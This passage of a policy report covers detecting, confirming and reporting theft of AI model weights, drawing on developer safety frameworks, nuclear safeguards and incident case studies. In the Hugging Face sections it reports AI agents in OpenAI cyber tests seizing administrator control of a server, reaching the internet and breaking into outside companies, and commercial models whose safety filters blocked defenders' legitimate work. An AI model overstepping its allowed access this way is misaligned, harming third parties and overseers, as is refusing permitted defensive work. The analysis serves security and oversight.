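OpenAI has published part of such a rule. In August 2026 it described a system that monitors its AI agents for unauthorised access and data theft, and said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert. The 30-minute target covers only the alert, so whoever receives it needs a separate deadline for responding.

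### If-then commitments

AI companies' safety policies already use a related idea, the if-then commitment, in which a company commits to having certain protections in place if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first policy appeared that September, and twelve developers later had one. If-then commitments are appealing because people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A company may also find it easier to accept an expensive measure while it is still hypothetical.

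A model's capability triggers these policies, whereas an event such as a bulk read triggers a theft tripwire. The policies matter for theft mainly because the protections they call for include securing the weights. Anthropic has carried out one such commitment. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company prepared stricter protections, called ASL-3, before any of its models clearly needed them, and that Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under them. ASL-3 covers misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

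### What the frameworks promise about weights

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own plans are weaker, and it says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons-related models, and for those that could automate AI research it promises ambitious security research and much closer monitoring of its own staff and systems.

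The dates are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic (2026) lists public goals that it may revise. It aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so some improvements might come months after the models that most need them. The first phase of a project on extreme security has already slipped from May to September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), because the company wanted the same people to work on its general security improvements. Anthropic considers that phase broadly complete, though it put little work into the matching physical controls.

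Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. It recommends "level 2+" for models that could greatly assist weapons development, cyber attacks or manipulation. This level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities, but argues that tighter security would slow innovation too much. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it.

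Google also allows itself to proceed with security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer's security were equally weak, each could pass that test. The framework sets "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous capability. Crossing one leads to a response plan, but the plan may be to move the threshold if Google thinks the danger is still distant. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be badly calibrated, but it would be dangerous for a theft tripwire, because staff would be deciding whether to move the threshold while data was leaving. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security level but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

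Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capabilities in areas such as biology trigger security controls, but the framework does not yet specify the response to Critical ones. OpenAI has also reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025).

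| Developer | Security for the most capable models | If security falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Promises delay only in certain competitive situations; would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
| Google | Level 4, provided the whole field adopts it | Proceeds if it judges its own security adequate |
| OpenAI | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Holds back release at High, and requires safeguards during development at Critical; may adjust both if a rival does not |

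### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic argues that one developer's pause could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Under its current policy, it therefore promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a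 significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic (2026) adds in its published version history that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releases remain, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. That is a little harsh, because the promises about competitors do have content. But they rarely bind, because they apply only when Anthropic is sure of its lead or of its rivals' safety, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell.

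The withdrawal is strong evidence that a company will not keep a promise if it expects doing so to put it behind competitors. Anthropic dropped this promise before the problem it describes had arisen. It had also narrowed a promise in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop. Its reasons were that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through the public product.

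Developers can still make real sacrifices when they face an immediate problem. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Later that month it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The pause also followed the July break-in at Hugging Face.

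Promises about responding to a theft should be easier to keep than promises to pause. Blocking a server for a day will not let a rival take over the market, and a company has its own reasons to protect its weights. It has much less reason to take its main product offline for a week to protect the public, so the plan should settle that decision in particular beforehand. Advance notice of changes would also help. Anthropic's policy only requires it to publish a revision by the day the revision takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. A developer could give a month's notice before weakening a tripwire and leave a copy of the plan with a government agency.

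### Quantities and deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has used fixed thresholds and deadlines for decades. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* stresses that this amount differs from the critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for manufacturing losses.

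The deadline depends on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA (2022) gives these values in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in spent fuel | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
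| Highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The IAEA calls these deadlines timeliness goals and uses them to decide how often to inspect. Some are longer than the conversion time. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have it in weapon form about three weeks before the deadline for detecting the diversion. For reasons like this, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, questions whether detection would be timely. But conversion time excludes transport and weapon assembly, so the real margin is somewhat better than the table suggests. A state also cannot count on going undetected until the deadline.

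For weights, the significant quantity would be the smallest amount of data from which a thief could rebuild a working model, which for Large 4 might be as little as 13 gigabytes. Conversion takes very little time, apart from any repair needed after compression, so the theft has to be detected during the copying. With egress limited to 1 megabyte a second, copying 13 gigabytes out would take 3.6 hours. A detection deadline set at half that time would be under two hours, compared with the month the IAEA allows for plutonium.

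For chips, the significant quantity would be the number that could finish a dangerous training run before the next check. On the earlier assumptions for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 missing H100-equivalents would need 145 days, so a yearly stocktake could miss the whole run. A monthly stocktake would reveal the loss before they had done more than about a fifth of the work. If 10,000 were missing, the run would take four years, so a yearly stocktake would be enough for now.

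The analogy with nuclear safeguards has three limits. Nuclear inspectors check whether any material is missing, which also works for chips, but a thief who copies weights leaves nothing missing. An AI threshold also needs a date for its next revision, because training can become more efficient each year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. If training efficiency doubled each year, a threshold of 100,000 chips would have to fall to 50,000 a year later. Finally, IAEA inspectors are independent of the operators they inspect and enter sites under agreements with states, whereas an AI company's own employees may choose the tripwire, monitor it and decide whether anyone has crossed it.

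### A sample response table

The table below is an illustration, not any organisation's actual plan. Its thresholds are examples that a developer or government would need to test against its own false alarms.

| Tripwire | Owner | First hour | First day | Who may authorise more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained bulk read: over 10 GB of weights with no matching job | Developer's security duty officer | Block the server's outgoing traffic, suspend the account, save the logs | Work out how much left and by what route; look for other accounts behaving the same way | Chief executive, to take the model offline |
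| Somebody opens a decoy file outside the company | Developer's head of incident response | Stop all exports of weights; list the files kept beside the decoy | Replace keys and passwords, trace how the decoy left, call the agreed government contact | Chief executive inside the company; law enforcement outside it |
| 1,000 chips at a licensed site miss their location signals for 24 hours | Licence holder's compliance officer | Repeat the signals; ask the site manager to explain | Inspect by video, hold further deliveries, tell BIS if the chips are still missing | BIS, to send inspectors or suspend the licence |
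| Suspected hidden cluster: two independent sources point to an undeclared site above 10 MW | Lead analyst at an intelligence agency | Record the evidence and protect the sources | Order new images; compare chip and electricity records | Head of government, to confront the other state |

The first hour matters most for the bulk read, because the copy may still be incomplete. An opened decoy means something has already left, so the first hour's work can only limit further losses. A hidden cluster needs weeks or months to train a frontier model, so an hour makes no difference. In that case, the deadlines are meant to stop a suspicion from going unresolved because nobody is responsible for it.

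A thousand chips would take about 40 years to complete a frontier training run. The threshold is this low because smugglers can collect chips in batches from many sites, and a hundred batches of that size would make 100,000 chips. BIS would have to add up the reports, since no single licence holder could see the total.

Each row also needs a rule for when to end the response. The export block triggered by an opened decoy could end once investigators know how the decoy got out and have closed that route. The agency could review the suspected cluster every month and close the case only when it has an innocent explanation for the site, such as a cryptocurrency mine.

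### Automatic and discretionary steps

A computer can block a server in seconds, whereas a person may need to wake up, read the alert and ring a colleague. But a computer will also block a server that is doing something unusual and legitimate. Suppose *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the harm that an immediate block prevents compared with waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of interrupting honest work. An automatic block is worth having if

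***p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.**

If a theft would do 100 times as much harm as a block, blocking automatically is worthwhile once about one alarm in a hundred is real. Cutting off one server's bulk traffic for an hour does little enough harm to meet that condition fairly often. Taking a model away from all its customers does much more harm, so it needs better evidence.

A competitor or hostile state that learned what triggers an automatic response could also set it off on purpose, either to interrupt a developer's service or to do it so often that staff turn the response off. With chips, a network failure could stop thousands from reporting at once, and automatically suspending the licence would then punish an honest customer. Automatic steps should therefore be narrow and easy to reverse. A developer can tell the public that it has tripwires, which may deter some thieves, but it should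 keep the thresholds secret so that nobody can stay just below them.

Discretion is useful in an insider case. For example, automatically suspending the engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's conference room would probably have warned him before the company could film him going back. A plan can protect the weights immediately without alerting the suspect, such as by pausing all large exports for "maintenance".

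People given discretion to respond may not use it. OpenAI's sequence of an advisory group, company leaders and a board committee suits a release decision that can wait a week, but it would be far too slow to stop a copy that takes hours. One remedy is a timed default. If the duty officer does not answer within ten minutes, the decision passes to the deputy, and if nobody answers within twenty, the system blocks the traffic automatically. Anyone who wants to keep a suspicious transfer running then needs approval.

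### What the exercises found

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented crisis, which is an inexpensive way to find out whether more than one person thinks they are in charge. In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. CISA reported that more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia responding to a simulated cyber attack involving an AI system. According to CyberScoop, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department took part. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) names three of the companies.

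Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Firstpost reports that the exercise helped CISA and the companies identify whom to contact on each side, which suggests that neither side had a complete list of contacts beforehand. CISA held a second exercise and planned to put the lessons from both into a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

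An exercise in Washington in April 2025 dealt more directly with covert acquisition. Participants playing the CIA, the State Department, China and others received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes teams struggling to verify the intelligence and agree on a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. A plan that covers only a few specific tripwires is a more modest aim.

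*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise set at a higher level of government. The players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to rogue AI agents attacking computer systems around the world.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed model for large-scale attacks, and the officials debated when this became a national crisis rather than a routine problem. The scenario then introduced an equally capable model whose weights anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had held over the first model's developer. A stolen model would leave a government in much the same position,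 because whoever holds the weights has no reason to obey the original developer.

None of these organisers describes the exercise as a rehearsal of weight theft. A developer could rehearse a theft without inventing a crisis, by having a trusted tester start an unannounced bulk read of dummy weights and timing how long the owner takes to block it. A tabletop discussion cannot measure that response time.

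Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* proposes that US intelligence agencies develop indicators of dangerous AI capabilities and tie them to defined responses, such as stronger export controls. It also proposes a council of experts that would meet when an AI incident passed a set level of severity, with security-cleared specialists on call to advise it. The memo leaves the government to choose that level. If officials wait until an incident is under way to choose it, they will have the same argument as the ministers in RAND's European sessions, with less time to settle it.

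## Confirming a suspected theft

A single alarm can justify blocking a server, but a developer needs better evidence of a theft before it takes its main product offline or accuses somebody. Investigators have to establish what the intruder accessed, whether any data was taken, and who took it. They also have to judge how sure they are of each answer.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose a theft occurs on one day in 1,000, and a detector catches 99 per cent of thefts but also fires on 0.1 per cent of days without a theft. In 100,000 days there would be 100 thefts, and the detector would fire for 99 of them. It would also fire on about 100 of the 99,900 days without a theft. About half of the alarms would therefore be false, because thefts are so rare that even a 0.1 per cent error rate produces about as many false alarms as real ones.

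The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

**odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is a theft ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none).**

The odds of theft start at 1 to 999. The fraction is 99 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent, or 990, so one alarm raises the odds to 0.99 to 1. A second signal multiplies the odds again by its own fraction.

| Evidence | Odds of a theft | Chance of a theft |
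|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.99 to 1 | 50% |
| A second, equally good detector also fires | 981 to 1 | 99.9% |
| A weaker second detector also fires (it catches 90% of thefts and fires on 1% of innocent days) | 89 to 1 | 98.9% |
| A second, equally good detector stays silent | 1 to 101 | 1% |
| The second detector fires, but half of the first one's false alarms set it off too | 2 to 1 | 66% |

Even a mediocre second detector helps a great deal, as long as its mistakes have different causes from the first's. The last row shows the result when the causes are shared. For example, a routine backup to another data centre could set off both an alarm for bulk reading and an alarm for heavy outgoing traffic. An opened decoy file or a badge record would be a better check on either alarm.

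Half of all automatic shutdowns triggered by a single alarm would be mistakes, compared with about one in 1,000 of those triggered by two good independent alarms. A developer can therefore let the first alarm block one server and require a second before taking drastic action. Requiring two alarms for every step would miss more thefts; with the weaker second detector, the pair would catch only 89 per cent.

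The second signal also has to arrive in time. The compressed copy of Mistral's Large 4 would take two minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit connection, so the first block has to stay in place while somebody looks for confirmation.

The result also depends on the assumed rate of theft, and nobody knows the true rate. One theft in 1,000 days is one every two years and nine months. If the rate were one in 10,000 days, a single alarm would be right only 9 per cent of the time, and two good independent alarms together would be right 99 per cent of the time. The false-alarm rate must also be calculated for the whole company. A detector that fires on 0.1 per cent of days without a theft at each of 1,000 servers will raise about one false alarm a day.

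### From an alarm to a finding

Investigators first save the evidence by copying the logs, disks and memory of the affected machines to a place the intruder cannot reach. Removing the intruder before the copying is finished can destroy evidence, because switching off a machine clears its memory and rebuilding it wipes the disk.

They then list every account, key and machine the intruder controlled, and check what each one could open and what it did open. The intruder's access can extend far beyond the system first breached. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, suffered a breach in October 2026. One customer, the coding company Cursor, says a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that passwords left in those records then led to a tampered software extension on Cursor's marketplace.

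Reports of a breach can also overstate what the intruder reached. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also accessed the systems of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI later explained that the agents had broken into one customer's application hosted on Modal, and that Modal had confirmed its own platform was intact.

The volume of evidence can slow an investigation. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence, list the affected credentials (passwords and keys) and separate real damage from decoy activity, which took hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender analysing attack code from an attacker, and blocked the requests.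 It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

To decide whether data left the network, investigators compare how much data a machine read with how much it sent, and check where it sent the data. They also look for places where an intruder might have gathered files before moving them out.

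Identifying the thief usually takes longest. Investigators can find the account that was used in the logs, but its owner may be another victim. Camera footage or a badge record may show who was at the keyboard. Showing that a state sent that person is even harder, because intruders can rent the same servers as a known group or copy its tools.

Investigators should give each finding its own level of confidence. In a hypothetical case, they might have high confidence that an engineer's account read 200 gigabytes of weights on 3 March, because two separate logs recorded it, but only moderate confidence that the data left, because outgoing traffic rose by a similar amount but nobody captured the contents. They might have low confidence that a foreign state was responsible if the only evidence were a rented server that a known group had used before. A single verdict of "probable state theft" would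 hide these differences from the people deciding how to respond.

### Proving that nothing left

Investigators can prove a theft with one good piece of evidence, such as a copy of the weights on a seized disk. To prove that no theft happened, they have to rule out every route for the whole time the intruder had access, and they may not know when that time began.

Hugging Face reported in its notice that it had verified its software packages as clean. This is a stronger reassurance than a claim that no files were copied, because a defender can detect tampering by comparing a file with a trusted copy. The same comparison cannot show that a file is still secret, since copying leaves the file unchanged.

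The absence of alerts proves little if the intruder looks like a legitimate user. In the Fireworks breach, an intruder used valid Fireworks credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and David recounts that Uber's alerts never fired.

A clean search, like the shortage of publicly known thefts, is reassuring only if a theft would probably have been detected. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the weights were stolen. If the logs had a 90 per cent chance of showing the weights being copied, finding nothing lowers the chance of a theft to 9 per cent. If those logs cover only half of the intrusion, the chance is still 35 per cent.

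Adding up all the data that left can give a much firmer answer. If a trustworthy counter at the edge of the network shows that the protected system sent out 5 gigabytes during the intrusion, then even the smallest version of Large 4, at 13 gigabytes, can't have left that way, whatever those 5 gigabytes contained. This doesn't rule out a stolen disk, and it doesn't help if the system normally sends out a terabyte of answers a day. A tight egress limit therefore slows a thief and can also let a developer show afterwards that its weights weren't stolen over the network.

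### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

The two companies' own statements give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm at OpenAI leads responders to agents misusing an internal software server during a cyber test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | A second alarm reveals that agents have taken administrator control of that server. OpenAI takes it offline and saves its storage. |
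| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity in its research systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face match their evidence. |
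| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible. |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that it was the source. The detectors had already worked by then, and the June responders even connected the activity to the right test. But a cyber test is supposed to include attacks, which probably made the alarm easier to dismiss. After the second alarm, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how important the agents' improvised message board was. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

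The attack on Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday. The company afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Its later technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions beginning on 9 July. Hugging Face could reconstruct them because the agents had left logs on an outside service, which a more careful intruder might not have done.

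The last delay occurred because each company had only part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face also reported finding the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's software server in its investigation. Together, these three matches made coincidence very unlikely.

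OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in touch three days earlier, when OpenAI was asking questions as a possible victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, puts the contact four days earlier. Hugging Face's public notice did not name the server or the storage account. If Hugging Face already knew of them, telling OpenAI privately might have settled the matter on the first call.

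The findings kept changing after the source was known. OpenAI (2026) called its initial findings preliminary, and a week later added that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face was at first unsure whether the intruder had reached customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) gives the later finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently related to the cyber tests. OpenAI's August report said that agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

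The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent review. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The review therefore provides no independent check on how OpenAI handled the two earlier alarms.

Attribution was also unusually easy here because the company responsible had its own logs and came forward. An intelligence service that had stolen weights would not come forward with logs, so investigators would probably need longer than nine days.

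### The changing account of the Fireworks breach

Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. It began telling customers the next day, according to the Taiwanese report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), and published its first notice on 9 October. The notice said that an intruder had reached stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in a limited number of customer accounts. At that point, Fireworks had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models, datasets or personal information, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

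On 9 November, 34 days after the discovery, an updated notice added billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". The first notice had reported what a three-day-old investigation had found so far, but a customer could easily have read "no evidence of access" as "no access".

A second break-in complicates the comparison. On 23 October an intruder got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used that access to reach the machines and customer data. If the models were exposed only then, the first notice was correct when Fireworks published it. But Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the investigation of the early October breach uncovered the access to models. If so, the evidence was already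 there to find when the first notice came out.

The phrase "incomplete models" is unclear. It could mean models that had not finished training, which may still run, or fragments of a file, which may be useless. The Chinese report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) takes it to mean the weights of unfinished models. Fireworks' word "impact" also leaves open whether anyone copied them. A customer would need to know which files the intruder opened, how much data was transferred out and whether the files could run without the missing parts.

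Some customers learned of their losses weeks later than others. Da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor* reports that Fireworks alerted Uber on 9 October, and that Uber had established by 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal information. Fireworks did not contact Notion, a workplace software company, until 2 November. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the exposed data at first seemed to be artificial test records. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records might be involved, and the list was final on 8 November.

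Uber's data was in an environment that Uber had built, so it could probably examine the records itself. Notion had to wait for Fireworks because its data was in Fireworks' systems. A developer that keeps weights with an outside host might also have to wait for its host. Its contract should give it direct access to the host's logs and require the host to save them as soon as either side suspects a theft.

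Fireworks attributed the early October breach to a cybercriminal group that makes money by reselling access to AI models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks investigated, and describes the group as well known but does not name it. Fireworks did not say who was behind the second break-in. The first group's motive makes a deliberate theft of weights less likely, but it does not show what the group copied once inside.

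Later corrections don't mean an investigation has failed. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an organisation would fail by changing a claim silently, whereas a dated correction preserves what it knew at each point. Fireworks' first notice would have been harder to misread if it had also listed which records investigators had checked and what they still had to examine.

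### Recognising a stolen model

Sometimes the owner can't tell from the logs whether its weights were stolen, and months later a suspiciously similar model appears. The owner can then test whether the new model was derived from the owner's weights.

If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can compare them directly with its own. Finished weights keep traces of the random numbers from which training started, and UnemploymentLabs used these traces to link Chinese models to Nvidia's chips. Models trained separately start from different numbers, so a close resemblance between two models' weights is strong evidence of a common origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every pair with shared ancestry. Its tests still worked after one model in a pair had been trained much further,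 and a second version also withstood deliberate attempts to disguise the weights.

This kind of test can distinguish theft from distillation. A distilled model may behave like the original, but its weights started from different random numbers. Similar behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of stolen weights.

When the suspect model is available only as an online service, the owner has to rely on its answers. One method uses the order of the owner's training data. Models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the owner shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern for that order, so a match suggests that the suspect model was derived from the owner's. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tested this on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12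 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a match that strong would occur by chance no more than about once in 100 million tries. But the test needs an estimate of the probability the suspect model assigns to a given text, which a closed service may not reveal.

An owner can also plant a watermark before any theft by training the model to give odd answers to a set of secret questions. If an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each odd answer, the chance that it gives at least five when asked 20 of the questions is less than one in 60 billion. The evidence can therefore survive even if further training erases three-quarters of the watermark.

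Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without making it less useful (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025). The pairs persisted after ordinary further training. A large supply helps because asking a question reveals it to whoever runs the suspect model, who can then block it. With enough pairs, an owner could also give each copy of its model a different set to find out which copy the thief took.

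Fingerprints that survive ordinary training may still fail against a thief who expects the model to be tested for them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that defeated all ten of the recent schemes they tested while keeping the model useful. A match can still be strong evidence, but failing to find one does not clear a suspect who had reason to remove the fingerprint.

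The owner also needs to show that it wrote the secret questions before seeing the suspect's answers, which it can do by leaving a sealed, dated copy of the questions with an independent party before releasing the model. Even then, a match shows where the weights came from but doesn't identify the thief, since the company running the model may have bought or downloaded a copy from somebody else.

All of these tests require access to the suspect model's weights or outputs. The owner can use them if a company sells the stolen model to the public or someone posts it online, but not if an intelligence service runs it on its own machines for its own analysts.

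## Reporting a theft to governments

A developer that suspects a theft must decide whether to tell a government, often before its investigators are sure what happened. Several laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but most of these duties apply only after someone is harmed. In December 2026, the only text that named the theft of weights without also requiring an injury was the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

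### Who must report what

California's SB 53, the first of the American state laws, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Carahsoft, a supplier of software to governments, gives the same date for the reporting duty in Illinois.

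The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice adds specific deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can follow the Code or show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

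The main US federal law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It covers companies that run critical infrastructure, but they have no duty to report under it until CISA issues a final rule. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that the agency hoped to finish the rule within about two months. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on 4 September, more than two years after CISA proposed it.

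| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury, or one of three other critical safety incidents | On discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | When the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
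| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Not specified | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | When the developer learns of its model's involvement | 5 days | Same as the Act | None of its own, though the Act's fines still apply |
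| US, CIRCIA (rule pending in September 2026) | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company | When the company reasonably believes that it has occurred | 72 hours | CISA | None until the rule takes effect |

All three state laws also require developers to warn a suitable police or safety agency within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

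Listed companies such as Google may also have to inform investors. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule giving them four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it was material. The disclosure is public, so the thief can read it.

### A theft that has not hurt anybody

None of the three state laws would require a developer to report that it had found somebody had copied its weights, if the theft had not hurt anybody yet and nobody knew who did it.

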